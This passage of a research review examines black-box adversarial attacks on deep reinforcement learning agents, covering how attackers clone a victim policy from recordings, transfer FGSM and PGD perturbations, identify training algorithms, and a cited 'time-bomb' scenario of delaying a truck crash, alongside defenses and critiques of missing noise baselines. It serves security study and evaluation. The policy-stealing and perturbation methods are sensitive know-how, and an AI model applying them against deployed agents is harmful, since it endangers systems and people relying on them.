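The second attack does test transfer. At each step, the attacker uses FGSM with a budget of 0.01 to look for a perturbation that changes the copy's action. If the attacker finds one, it shows the altered observation to the victim and counts a success if the victim's action changes too. CartPole measures angles in radians, so the budget allows an error of about 0.6 degrees in the pole's angle. The table shows the average number of successes per 500-step episode, over 100 episodes, and the share of steps this represents.

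| Victim | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175.11 (35.0%) | 78.19 (15.6%) | 3.30 (0.7%) |
| A2C | 156.44 (31.3%) | 151.47 (30.3%) | 21.58 (4.3%) |
| PPO2 | 173.94 (34.8%) | 112.96 (22.6%) | 74.71 (14.9%) |

Attacks succeeded more often with more recordings against every victim. Cutting the recordings from 5,000 to 2,500 eliminated more than half of the successes against the DQN but almost none against A2C. Some of this may be chance, because each cell is based on only one copy.

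The percentages divide the successes by all steps, including those where FGSM found no perturbation that changed the copy's action, so they are not transfer rates. The 0.7% for the DQN could mean that perturbations rarely transferred, or that the attacker rarely had one to try. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the experiment supports the hypothesis that copy and victim have similar decision boundaries. That would be easier to accept if the experiment had included random noise as a baseline.

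With only four inputs, random noise could change a substantial share of the actions that a copy-based attack can. Suppose the victim's rule is roughly linear near the boundary between its two actions, and the observations are spread evenly around that boundary. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 on each input would then change at least 19% of the actions that an attack using a perfect copy could change, and up to 50% if a single input dominates. Since the best copies changed between 156 and 175 actions per episode, random noise should change about 30 or more. By this estimate, which only a measurement could confirm, the copies of the DQN and of A2C from 1,000 recorded steps did worse than noise, while those from 5,000 steps probably did better.

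Behzadan and Hsu also do not report the victims' returns in this attack. The counts refer to episodes of 500 steps, the full length of a CartPole episode. Either the victims acted on the altered observations and still achieved a perfect score with a third of their actions changed, or they did not act on them and the experiment never delivered the attack. It is quite plausible that the changes were harmless, because so small a perturbation can only change the action where the victim's policy rates both actions almost equally, and a wrong push there is easy to correct at the next step. In the first attack, by contrast, fewer than ten wrong pushes in quick succession brought down the pole.

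### How much the recordings contribute

Five thousand steps correspond to ten full episodes of CartPole, which an observer could collect very quickly. After 5,000 training updates on these recordings, the DQfD copy also practiced in the attacker's simulator, with rewards. The training curves cover 100,000 steps, as many as the DQN victim's entire training.

An attacker with a simulator and a reward could also train a surrogate from scratch, as Huang and colleagues did. Behzadan and Hsu do not compare their copies with an agent that practices for the same 100,000 steps without recordings, which would show how much the recordings contribute. More attacks transferred from copies trained with 5,000 recorded steps than from those with 1,000, which suggests that the recordings help, since all copies had the simulator. This does not show that a few thousand steps would be enough for an attacker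 who has only the recordings.

### Hiding a policy by acting at random

If recordings are all that an attacker needs, an owner might try to make the agent's behavior harder to learn from. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, had already worked out what this involves for an agent that must reach a goal while somebody watches. Suppose the agent moves from a given state to one of two others, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. They measure the information that one observed move gives away as

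$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}.$$

This is 2 when both moves are equally likely and about 5.6 when $p = 0.9$. It is infinite when the agent always makes the same move, because a single observation then reveals the rule. But the total also depends on how many moves the observer sees. In a grid world, Karabag and colleagues compared their policy with policies that made the agent's path as unpredictable as possible. When those policies could take long paths, the observer learned them well despite the randomness because it saw more moves. A controller that has to run all day also gives an observer many moves to learn from.

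Random actions also lower the agent's return. In the paper on imitation, Behzadan and Hsu therefore sketched a defense called constrained randomization of policy, in which the agent chooses at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. For each alternative $a'$ to the best action $a$, the agent computes the loss $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$, and it is supposed to admit only alternatives whose loss is below a limit $\Omega_{max}$. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and admits actions whose loss is at least $\Omega_{max}$, so an agent that followed it would choose among its best action and its worst ones.

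*Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2021) corrected the condition and tested the defense. The agent takes its best action with probability $\delta$, and otherwise picks at random among the alternatives whose estimated value is within $\rho$ of the best. The expected loss over $N$ steps is at most $N(1-\delta)\rho$. For example, with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.02$, the expected loss over 500 steps is at most 5 points. The bound relies on the agent's value estimates, so the true loss can be larger.

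They trained DQfD imitators on recordings of randomized agents in Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders. Early in training, these imitators generally scored below imitators of the undefended agents. The defense thus seems to delay copying rather than prevent it. This fits the paper's simplified analysis, in which an attacker needs $1/\delta$ times as many samples to see a given number of best actions, or twice as many at $\delta = 0.5$.

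One of Piazza and Behzadan's CartPole agents took an action other than its preferred one at 946 of 2,000 steps and still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in all ten episodes. This agent used a variant of the condition that compares an action's value with that of the previous state. Its result makes it more likely that the 175 changed actions per episode in the transfer experiment did no harm. It also points to a weakness of the defense, because the agent randomizes where its choice hardly matters and stays predictable where a wrong action would do harm, which is where an attacker most needs an accurate copy. Piazza and Behzadan measured only how well the imitators played, not whether perturbations computed on them transferred.

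### Adversarial policy ensembles

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, tried to make a policy impossible to clone even from unlimited recordings. The owner trains several expert policies and randomly picks one to play each whole episode. The recordings do not show which expert was playing, so a behavior clone learns a mixture of all of them at every state. If one expert goes around an obstacle to the left and another to the right, the clone keeps changing direction.

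The training exploits this deliberately. It maximizes

$$J = R_{\text{ensemble}} - \beta R_{\text{clone}},$$

where the two terms are the expected returns of the ensemble and of a perfect clone of it, and $\beta$ sets how much the owner is willing to sacrifice to harm the clone. The test was a grid of 10 × 10 squares with the goal in one corner, a reward of −1 per step and episodes of at most 100 steps. Two experts trained in this way had an average return of −16.24, while a clone trained on a million recorded steps had −44.27. In a control experiment, an ordinary ensemble stopped before it was fully trained had a return of −16.74, and its clone had −16.67. The difference between ensemble and clone therefore comes from the adversarial training, not from mediocre play.

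The protection slows the owner's agent. An optimal policy reaches the goal in 9 steps on average, and the owner's agent takes about 80% longer. Part of the delay comes from deliberate detours and from squares where an expert stands still.

This defense also works only against an observer who looks at one state at a time. When Zhan and colleagues gave the observer a recurrent network, which can infer from earlier steps which expert is playing, the clone's return came close to the ensemble's. The simpler observer's clone earns a low return, but it may still be useful for computing perturbations, since the attacker never needs the clone to reach the goal.

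### Degrading the recordings

In a later experiment, Fan and colleagues tested how corrupting the recordings affected the damage done by the attack. They left the victim's behavior unchanged, but added noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaced 25% or 50% of the episodes with episodes from a random policy. They then refitted the attacker's models and counted the safety violations that the attack caused in three simulated robot tasks.

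With a drone flying in a circle, contaminating the recordings weakened the attack in 14 of 15 combinations of contamination and budget. With a car driving in a circle, the attack caused between 0.71 and 1.25 times as many violations as with clean recordings. With a drone flying along a corridor, this ratio ranged from 0.16 to 25. Some contaminated recordings therefore made the attack much stronger, even though the contamination raised the surrogate's prediction error by a factor of up to 100.

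Fan and colleagues also replaced the victim's recordings with recordings of a different policy trained for the same task. Across 11 pairs of policies, the median ratio of violations was 1.03. Keeping an agent's behavior secret may therefore offer little protection if similar agents operate in public.

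## Predicting the victim's next actions with a sequence model (2019)

Zhao and colleagues' attacker records what a trained agent observes and does, but knows nothing about its network or training algorithm. The agent no longer takes random actions to explore. The attacker needs neither the victim's rewards nor a replica of its environment to practice in, both of which Behzadan and Hsu's attacker had. Zhao and colleagues give the example of air combat, where one side can watch an enemy aircraft maneuver but cannot obtain the software that flies it.

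### A model with three inputs

A plain behavior clone predicts the victim's action from the current observation. Zhao and colleagues also use what came before, because an agent may rely on earlier frames, for example to see which way a ball is moving. They borrowed a design from machine translation, the sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in one sequence and produces another. Here the input is the recent history of the game and the output is a list of the victim's next actions:

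$$(\hat a_t, \ldots, \hat a_{t+m-1}) = f\big((a_{t-n}, \ldots, a_{t-1}),\; (s_{t-n}, \ldots, s_{t-1}),\; s_t\big).$$

The model predicts the victim's next $m$ actions, where $m$ is either 1 or 10, from the current observation $s_t$ and the actions and observations of the past $n$ steps. Past actions, past observations and the current observation each have a separate branch. The two branches for past data contain LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The branch for the current observation has no LSTM because its input is not a sequence. For Atari games, the branches that receive images begin with convolutional layers, which extract visual features. Each branch produces a vector, and the model makes $m$ copies of it, one for each predicted action. The model then adds the vectors from the three branches,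 and a final layer turns the sums into actions.

The attacker does not know how far back the victim looks, so it has to search for $n$. Zhao and colleagues train a model for every length from 0 to 50, each for 1% of the full training time, and keep the length that predicts held-out recordings best. They then train a model of that length for the full 500 passes through the data. The search takes about half as much training time as the final model.

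### How well the model predicts

Zhao and colleagues recorded 500 episodes from each agent and kept 10% of the data for evaluation. One Atari episode can contain thousands of decisions, so 500 episodes provide far more data than the 5,000 steps that Behzadan and Hsu used. The table shows the accuracies for victims trained with DQN.

| Game | Actions predicted | Accuracy | Past steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
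| CartPole | 1 | 93% | 50 |
| CartPole | 10 | 83% | 50 |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 86% | 10 |
| Space Invaders | 10 | 82% | 5 |
| Pong | 1 | 97% | 2 |
| Pong | 10 | 97% | 10 |

These numbers are hard to judge because the paper doesn't compare them with a simple predictor, such as one that always names the victim's most common action. In CartPole, the 93% is clearly better than that predictor, which would be right about half the time because an agent that pushed mostly one way would soon run the cart off its track. In the two Atari games, that predictor's score would depend on how often the victim uses each action, which Zhao and colleagues do not report.

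Predicting that the victim will repeat its last action could be much more accurate. If the victim holds each action for $k$ steps on average, this prediction is right in a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of steps. It would match the 86% for Space Invaders if the victim held its actions for about 7 steps, and the 97% for Pong at about 33 steps. The Pong result is also suspicious because the model was just as accurate over ten actions as over one, although an action nine steps ahead should be harder to predict than the next one. Perhaps the victim rarely changed its action, or its games were so similar that the model could memorize them.

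The 50 past steps for CartPole are also odd, because the four numbers in the current observation describe the cart and the pole completely, and a standard agent uses nothing else. Fifty steps was the longest history the search allowed, and a model that does best with such a long history is probably predicting partly from the pattern of earlier pushes.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied this problem in imitators that receive past observations. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, an imitator that repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one at which the driver pulls away. If it drove the car itself, it would never pull away. To detect such copying, they trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from only its previous nine actions. In all six simulated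 robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller.

Wen and colleagues' imitators had to infer the previous action from two successive observations. Zhao and colleagues' model receives it directly through a separate branch, so the shortcut of relying on past actions is even easier to learn. This could be a serious problem for an attacker, because the perturbation changes only $s_t$, not the recorded history. If the copy predicts mostly from the history, its gradient with respect to $s_t$ may contain little information about how the victim uses the current frame, even if its predictions are accurate.

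### Random noise lowers the return about as much

The attack begins once the attacker has watched the victim for $n$ steps and can fill the model's history. From then on, the attacker perturbs every new observation, using FGSM or PGD on the model. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues added random Gaussian noise. They compared the methods at equal $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and averaged over 20 runs. The victims were DQN, A2C and Rainbow agents in CartPole and DQN agents in the two Atari games. (Rainbow is an extended version of DQN.)

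In CartPole, Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a perturbation changed the victim's action. FGSM and PGD did so more often than random noise for all three training algorithms. But in all three games, noise reduced the return about as much as FGSM or PGD did, and larger perturbations reduced it more. The researchers concluded that earlier studies should have used random noise as their baseline.

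The result is less surprising for CartPole than for the Atari games. By the $\sqrt d$ argument, a gradient step has at most twice the effect of noise on CartPole's four inputs, but up to 84 times the effect on an Atari frame. Zhao and colleagues report how often actions changed for CartPole, but not for the Atari games. In Pong and Space Invaders, attacks computed from the copy lowered the return barely more than noise did, and we don't know whether they changed actions more often.

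The comparison is also imprecise. The plotted results have wide error bars because the damage depends heavily on the situation in which the attack begins. With 20 runs per method, a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations could easily be chance, so a modest advantage for the copy may have gone unnoticed. An advantage close to a factor of 84 would have been obvious.

### Wrong actions that do no harm

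One explanation is that the additional wrong actions do not matter. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) tested how many of its own decisions a trained agent needs to keep 90% of its return. They ranked states by importance, let the agent choose its action in some of them, and made it repeat its previous action in the rest.

| Game | Steps at which the agent must choose, most important states first | The same, states in random order |
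|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 42% | 78% |
| Space Invaders | 93% | 100% |

A CartPole agent can lose control at almost a third of its steps, in states picked at random, and still do well. The share of wrong actions is lower than that, because the repeated action is sometimes the one the agent would have chosen anyway. This result fits the finding that FGSM and PGD changed more actions in CartPole without doing much more damage. Space Invaders doesn't fit this pattern well, because the agent there needed nearly all of its own decisions. That high share may be partly due to the ranking method, which worked poorly on several of the Atari games.

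The timing of errors also matters. Kos and Song perturbed a Pong agent's frames only when the agent's estimate of its prospects was high, which happens when it is about to score. About 120 such perturbations per episode were very effective, while 125 spread evenly over the episode had little effect. An attacker who perturbs every frame also hits the critical moments, but random noise added to every frame hits them too.

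Harmless errors can explain why changing more actions helps the attacker so little, but not why noise does so much damage.

### A poor gradient or a fragile victim

Suppose the copy's gradient has the correct sign on a share $p$ of the pixels. If the victim is roughly linear and all pixels matter equally, the copy's advantage over noise is a factor of $84\,(2p-1)$. This advantage disappears when $p$ is about 50.6%, barely better than guessing. So either the Pong model had learned almost nothing about how individual pixels influence the victim, despite its 97% accuracy, or the linear argument does not apply to this victim.

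The shortcut through past actions would explain a useless gradient. Kos and Song's experiment also gives this explanation some support, because the victim's own gradient did far better than noise in Pong. However, their experiment used a different training algorithm and smaller frames.

The victim also appears to have been unusually fragile. Zhao and colleagues report that a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, while the Space Invaders agent required at least 4.0. Spread over 7,056 pixels, a norm of 0.8 is a typical change of 0.0095 per pixel, or between two and three of the 255 brightness levels. Noise of about this size had little effect on Kos and Song's agent. If almost any disturbance makes an agent fail, choosing a better direction for the perturbation cannot make the attack much more effective. Inkawhich and colleagues had guarded against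 such fragility by training their victims with noise, which did not significantly reduce the agents' scores on clean frames.

Zhao and colleagues did not run a white-box attack on the same victims, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If an attack using the victim's own gradient had also done no better than noise, the copy would not have been the problem.

### When the victim leaves familiar states

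Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attack weakened as it went on. They suspect that it drives the victim into situations that are not in the recordings, where the copy's predictions are unreliable. An imitator that plays for itself has a similar problem, because its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes. The copy only computes perturbations, but a successful attack causes the victim to make wrong moves, which can have the same effect.

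The long history probably makes this worse. If the CartPole model takes the last 50 steps as input, a wrong push stays in that input for 50 steps, and a series of wrong pushes produces a pattern that the undisturbed victim would never have shown. A copy that uses only the current observation could recover as soon as the cart returned to a familiar position.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure the copy's accuracy during an attack. This would be easy to do by recording the attacked episodes, computing which action the victim would have taken on each clean observation, and checking how often the copy agrees. Without this measurement, other explanations for the weakening remain possible. For example, the victims still playing late in an episode may be the ones that started in safer situations.

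Unfamiliar states are a particular problem for an attacker who wants to force the victim to take the worst possible action. The recordings show which actions the victim prefers, but not what happens after the actions it avoids. Zhao and colleagues therefore doubt that an attacker who has only watched the victim could pick the most harmful action.

### Other comparisons with noise

In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) attacked a DQN agent in the driving simulator TORCS. Perturbations computed on an imitation of the victim lowered the return more than perturbations computed on a separately trained agent. Random noise was not effective at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1.

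Two features of this experiment favor the copy. Xiao and colleagues drew a single noise pattern and added it to every frame, and a constant pattern may disturb an agent less than new noise at each step. They also trained the copy on the values the victim assigned to all of its actions. These values show how close the victim is to switching to another action, and an attacker can obtain them only by querying the victim, not from a recording of its behavior.

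Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a much broader comparison, with teams of agents in 22 tasks. They fitted a copy to 5,000 recorded steps and compared it with five kinds of noise, always plotting the most damaging kind. They also tried a fixed pattern, different for each agent, that requires no recordings. It adds or subtracts the full budget on between 53% and 90% of the inputs, depending on the task, and leaves the rest unchanged. The pattern often did as much damage as the copy in two groups of tasks, where agents gather food on a grid or robots fetch shelves in a warehouse. But in StarCraft battles, it was hardly better than noise in three of six tasks.

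The food-gathering agents observe only 15 to 18 numbers, so the copy could not have had a large advantage. The warehouse robots observe between 71 and 351 numbers, for which a perfect copy should beat random signs by a factor of up to 8 to 19. A fixed pattern came close to the copy even in the warehouse, which suggests that the copy's gradients were poor, that the victims were fragile, or both. A copy trained on more than 5,000 steps might have done better, but Andam and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data.

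The evidence so far supports requiring a noise baseline more strongly than it supports the claim that copied policies are useless. The imitator built by Inkawhich and colleagues was effective even against agents trained with noise.

### One perturbation, a changed action later

With a model that predicts ten actions, the attacker can also compute a perturbation of the current frame that changes the model's prediction for a later step rather than the next one. Zhao and colleagues call this a "time-bomb" attack. In their example, an attacker wants a self-driving truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, leaving time to get away.

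The attacker perturbs one frame and leaves all later frames clean. The attack succeeds if the victim's action at the chosen step changes. The perturbation budget was 0.3, so each pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range. Zhao and colleagues fitted the model only to recordings of a DQN agent, then tested the perturbations on A2C and Rainbow agents. The 2020 version of the paper gives the success rate for each delay between the perturbed frame and the chosen step. The table below shows the rate for the immediate action (delay 0) and the average and range for delays of one to nine steps.

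| Game | Victim | Method | Delay 0 | Delays 1–9, average | Delays 1–9, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A2C | PGD | 68% | 65% | 50–76% |
| Pong | A2C | FGSM | 61% | 62% | 52–70% |
| Pong | Rainbow | PGD | 62% | 14% | 6–28% |
| Pong | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 16% | 10–26% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | PGD | 70% | 84% | 79–89% |
| Space Invaders | A2C | FGSM | 89% | 79% | 77–83% |
| Space Invaders | Rainbow | PGD | 93% | 74% | 48–89% |
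| Space Invaders | Rainbow | FGSM | 57% | 9% | 4–16% |

The success rate exceeded 70% for all agents in all games when the perturbation budget was above 0.7. However, perturbations of that size are not small, since they can turn a black pixel light gray.

Zhao and colleagues present the delayed effect as the one advantage of their perturbations over random noise. But the table has no results for noise, which might have done well. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.3 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 25, more than 30 times the norm that made the Pong agent fail when the attacker perturbed every frame.

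The experiments also lack a control without a perturbation, which matters most for the A2C agents because their success rates are nearly the same at every delay. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between A2C and Rainbow to Rainbow's greater complexity. A simpler explanation is that A2C learns a probability for each action, and agents of this type often draw their actions at random from these probabilities even after training. Kos and Song, whose agent used the closely related A3C, had to sample its action seven times per frame to find the most common one. If an agent draws its actions at random, two runs from the same state will soon differ without any attack. Two random picks from six equally likely actions differ 83% of the time, which is close to the A2C rates in Space Invaders, a game with six actions. Pong also has six actions, but they have only three distinct effects, so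 some of the changes counted there may have made no difference to the game. Zhao and colleagues say they switched off random exploration, which may or may not have included this kind of sampling.

### Does a diverging trajectory count as control?

Even if the victim never acts at random, one changed action can alter everything that follows. Suppose a perturbation makes a Pong agent move its paddle up instead of down. One step later the paddle is in a different place, and the agent responds with different moves. Its action five steps later may well differ from the one it would otherwise have taken, even though it has seen only clean frames since the perturbation and is playing correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe this mechanism and note that the new trajectory often makes little difference to the score.

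In some systems, almost any disturbance will change the agent's later actions, but the attacker can't control how. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined trained agents that control simulated bodies and started each one twice, from states 0.0001 apart. For the more complex bodies, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, the two trajectories moved apart exponentially. For simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the training methods produced agents whose trajectories came back together.

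To control the victim, the attacker would have to choose a particular action in advance and make the victim take it more often than it would without the attack. A perturbation aimed at step five would also have to affect step five more than steps four and six. In the truck example, the chosen action would have to be dangerous, and the truck would have to drive normally until then. Zhao and colleagues counted any change of action as a success and did not report what happened at the steps around the chosen one.

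The results for the Rainbow agent in Space Invaders are the best hint of an effect beyond mere divergence. FGSM changed the agent's immediate action in 57% of attempts but its later actions in only 9%, so not every disturbance changed its later play. PGD, with the same budget, changed the later actions in 74% of attempts, so it may have found perturbations with a delayed effect. In Pong, however, PGD had no such advantage over FGSM against the Rainbow agent.

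## Identifying the training algorithm, then cloning the agent (2020)

Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to every victim, whatever algorithm had trained it. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) argued that the algorithm matters. Their attacker guesses the algorithm from the victim's actions, then uses it to train the copy. Their main concern was theft, because a company that has spent heavily on training an agent could lose its advantage to anyone who can watch the agent work. They also used copies to compute perturbations against Pong agents and tested whether a copy inherits a hidden ownership mark.

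The attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and record what it observes and does, but cannot alter the observations. The recordings include the chosen actions but not their probabilities. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's network or training, but needs access to the environment and its reward to train hundreds of other agents.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that earns the same return as the victim. Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that takes the same actions, including the victim's mistakes. For the states $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ of an episode, let $a^*_i$ be the victim's actions and $a_i$ the copy's. Chen and colleagues require both

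$$\Big|E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a^*_i)\Big] - E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]\Big| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad E\big[d(\{a^*_i\}, \{a_i\})\big] \le \xi,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $d$ is a distance between the two policies' action distributions, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the errors the attacker will tolerate.

Two Pong agents can both win every game (high accuracy) while moving differently on most frames (low fidelity). A copy can also agree with the victim on 99% of frames and still lose, if the other 1% are the frames in which it should have reached the ball. A thief who wants a good Pong player needs accuracy, but fidelity is more useful to an attacker computing perturbations. Even high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the copy's gradients resemble the victim's, as the Pong model with 97% accuracy in the previous section may illustrate.

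### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues proved that extraction reduces to imitation learning. They assume that the attacker has an imitation algorithm whose copies stay, on average, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the victim's action distributions on any sequence of states. Such a copy satisfies both requirements under three conditions:

1. The attacker searches the same hypothesis class, meaning the same set of possible policies, as the imitation algorithm.
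2. The reward at stake in the steps where copy and victim act differently is less than $\delta$.
3. The tolerance $\xi$ is no smaller than $\epsilon$. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which does no harm in the experiments because they set the two equal.)

In the proof, fidelity follows directly from the assumption about the imitation algorithm. For accuracy, rewards can differ only at steps where the actions differ, so the gap in return cannot exceed the largest total reward available in that many steps. If the policies disagree at three steps of a CartPole episode and each step is worth one point, the gap is at most three points.

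The theorem therefore assumes good imitation without showing how many recordings that requires. It also compares the two policies on the same states, ignoring how the copy's actions affect which states come next. In a game of CartPole, a copy that makes ten wrong pushes in a row at the start drops the pole and loses nearly all of the 200 available points, not just ten. This matters to someone who steals the policy to play the game with it, but much less to an attacker who uses the copy only to plan attacks while the victim plays.

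Chen and colleagues interpret the first condition to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. This doesn't follow, because the set of policies a network can represent depends on its structure, not on the training algorithm. By default, four of their five algorithms used the same structure, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Experiments are needed to show whether knowing the algorithm helps the attacker.

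### Guessing the algorithm from the actions

The five candidate algorithms are DQN, A2C, PPO, ACER and ACKTR. The last four learn a policy directly. For both CartPole and Pong, Chen and colleagues trained "shadow" agents with each algorithm and kept 50 per algorithm that played well enough. They recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, which makes 12,500 sequences per game. Each sequence contained 200 actions. That is a full episode of CartPole but a small part of a Pong game, which can last up to 10,000 actions.

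An LSTM network then learned to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. The attacker records the victim's actions in several episodes, classifies each sequence with the network, and chooses the algorithm predicted most often.

The table shows how often the network classified a single sequence correctly; random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last four columns are for CartPole agents trained with settings that the shadow agents had not used.

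| Algorithm | Pong | CartPole | Learning rate +50% | Learning rate −20% | Twice the training steps | One more layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 68% | 82% | 73% | 86% | 71% | 72% |
| PPO | 86% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 83% | 65% |
| ACER | 99% | 54% | 58% | 52% | 71% | 59% |
| ACKTR | 93% | 82% | 86% | 91% | 87% | 66% |
| DQN | 100% | 95% | 80% | 72% | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 89% | 82.4% | 79% | 78.4% | 80% | 71.6% |

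The figures in the first two columns are probably too high. Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so a typical agent had about 40 sequences in the training set and ten in the test set. The network could therefore do well by recognizing individual agents. The changed settings are a better test because they required new agents. Average accuracy dropped only to between 72% and 80%, so the network must have learned something about the algorithms themselves, at least in CartPole (there is no such test for Pong).

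Taking the most frequent answer over several episodes may help less than expected. In CartPole, the network mistook 28% of ACER sequences for A2C and 19% for ACKTR. If every ACER agent produced the same mixture of answers, the most frequent one would almost always be correct. But if the errors are concentrated in a few agents, more episodes from one of those agents would only produce the same wrong answer again.

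Chen and colleagues changed parts of the network's input in Pong to see which ones affected its prediction. Upward moves early in the sequence pointed to A2C, early downward moves to ACKTR, and early idling to DQN. These patterns could be signatures of the algorithms, but they could also be habits of particular agents, since a paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is far away. Telling which would require testing the network on new Pong agents.

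### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Behzadan and Hsu had built their copies with DQfD. Chen and colleagues chose generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains two networks against each other. One is the copy, which plays the game. The other, the discriminator, receives pairs of an observation and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a pair came from the victim rather than the copy. Its training minimizes

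$$L_D = -E_{\text{victim}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - E_{\text{copy}}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big].$$

The copy learns by reinforcement learning, but its reward is the discriminator's output instead of the game's score. (The paper swaps the two terms of this loss, presumably by mistake, which would reward the copy for behaving unlike the victim.) Suppose the discriminator receives equally many pairs from both players, and the victim produces a certain pair three times as often as the copy. The best estimate of the probability that this pair came from the victim is then 0.75, so the copy gets a high reward for producing it more often. Once the copy produces every pair as often as the victim does, the best estimate is 0.5 for every pair and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two players.

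Unlike a behavior clone, a GAIL copy acts in the environment during training, so it also learns to return to situations the victim would normally be in. The attacker therefore needs access to the environment and has to choose a reinforcement learning algorithm for training the copy, a choice based on the guess from the first stage.

GAIL's results vary from run to run, so Chen and colleagues stopped each run after 100 iterations and started again until a copy earned as much reward as the victim. In their example with PPO, the first attempt failed and the second succeeded. This procedure selects copies by the game's real reward, so it selects for accuracy rather than fidelity.

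The evaluation covered only CartPole, with copies trained by PPO or DQN. Over 30 repetitions, copies often reached high returns when trained with the same algorithm as the victim, but rarely when trained with a different one. In one example, a PPO copy of an ACER victim never reached the victim's return.

This failure is surprising, since researchers developed imitation learning to copy people, who have no training algorithm to match. A limit of 100 iterations may have been too short for some combinations. The difficulty is specific to methods that train the copy by reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning doesn't require knowing the victim's algorithm, and the imitator that Inkawhich and colleagues trained on recorded actions worked well against victims trained with two different algorithms. Chen and colleagues did not compare GAIL with behavior cloning. They suggest that owners could protect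 an agent by developing a new training algorithm and keeping it secret, but this would do little to stop an attacker who uses behavior cloning.

### How closely the copies matched

To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues gave victim and copy the same states, drew 100 actions from each, and compared the resulting distributions $p$ and $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They define it as

$$d_{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = d_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,m\big) + d_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,m\big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q),$$

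where $d_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}$. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. For PPO, it was below 0.05 on 97% of states, almost as good as when they compared the victim with itself. The DQN copies also came close to their victims.

The victim and the copy can prefer different actions even when the divergence is below 0.05. If the victim pushes right with a probability of 41% and the copy with 59%, the divergence is 0.047 with logarithms to base 2 and smaller with natural logarithms. The 97% figure therefore does not measure how often the two choose the same action, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

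The most useful comparison in this test is the third, between the victim and a shadow agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm. The two often behaved very differently, so knowing the algorithm was not enough to reproduce the victim's behavior, and imitation contributed a great deal. But CartPole is a very simple task, and Chen and colleagues do not state how many of the victim's recorded trajectories GAIL needed, so one can't tell whether their attacker needs more or less data than the 5,000 steps that Behzadan and Hsu used.

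Agents trained on more complex tasks may be much harder to copy. In *FLARE*, a study of how to recognize stolen agents in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) tried to implement the extraction attack but could not produce good copies. They suggest that the tasks in the original work may have been simpler.

### Did the Pong attack need a copy?

For the attack, Chen and colleagues switched to Pong. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.15 to compute 1,000 perturbed frames on each surrogate and counted how often these frames fooled the victim, averaging over three repetitions. Surrogates whose algorithm matched the victim's were copies made with GAIL, and the others were shadow agents trained from scratch. The table shows the success rates, with those of the copies in bold.

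| Victim | A2C surrogate | PPO surrogate | ACER surrogate | ACKTR surrogate | DQN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | **62%** | 13% | 30% | 9.2% | 13% |
| PPO | 12% | **16%** | 15% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| ACER | 17% | 8.5% | **62%** | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| ACKTR | 30% | 22% | 22% | **42%** | 15% |
| DQN | 16% | 9.6% | 12% | 5.3% | **24%** |

The average success rate is 41% for the copies and 13% for the other surrogates. Chen and colleagues conclude that extraction significantly improves black-box attacks. However, the copies differ from the other surrogates both in imitating the victim and in sharing its algorithm. The experiment has no surrogate that shares the algorithm without imitating the victim.

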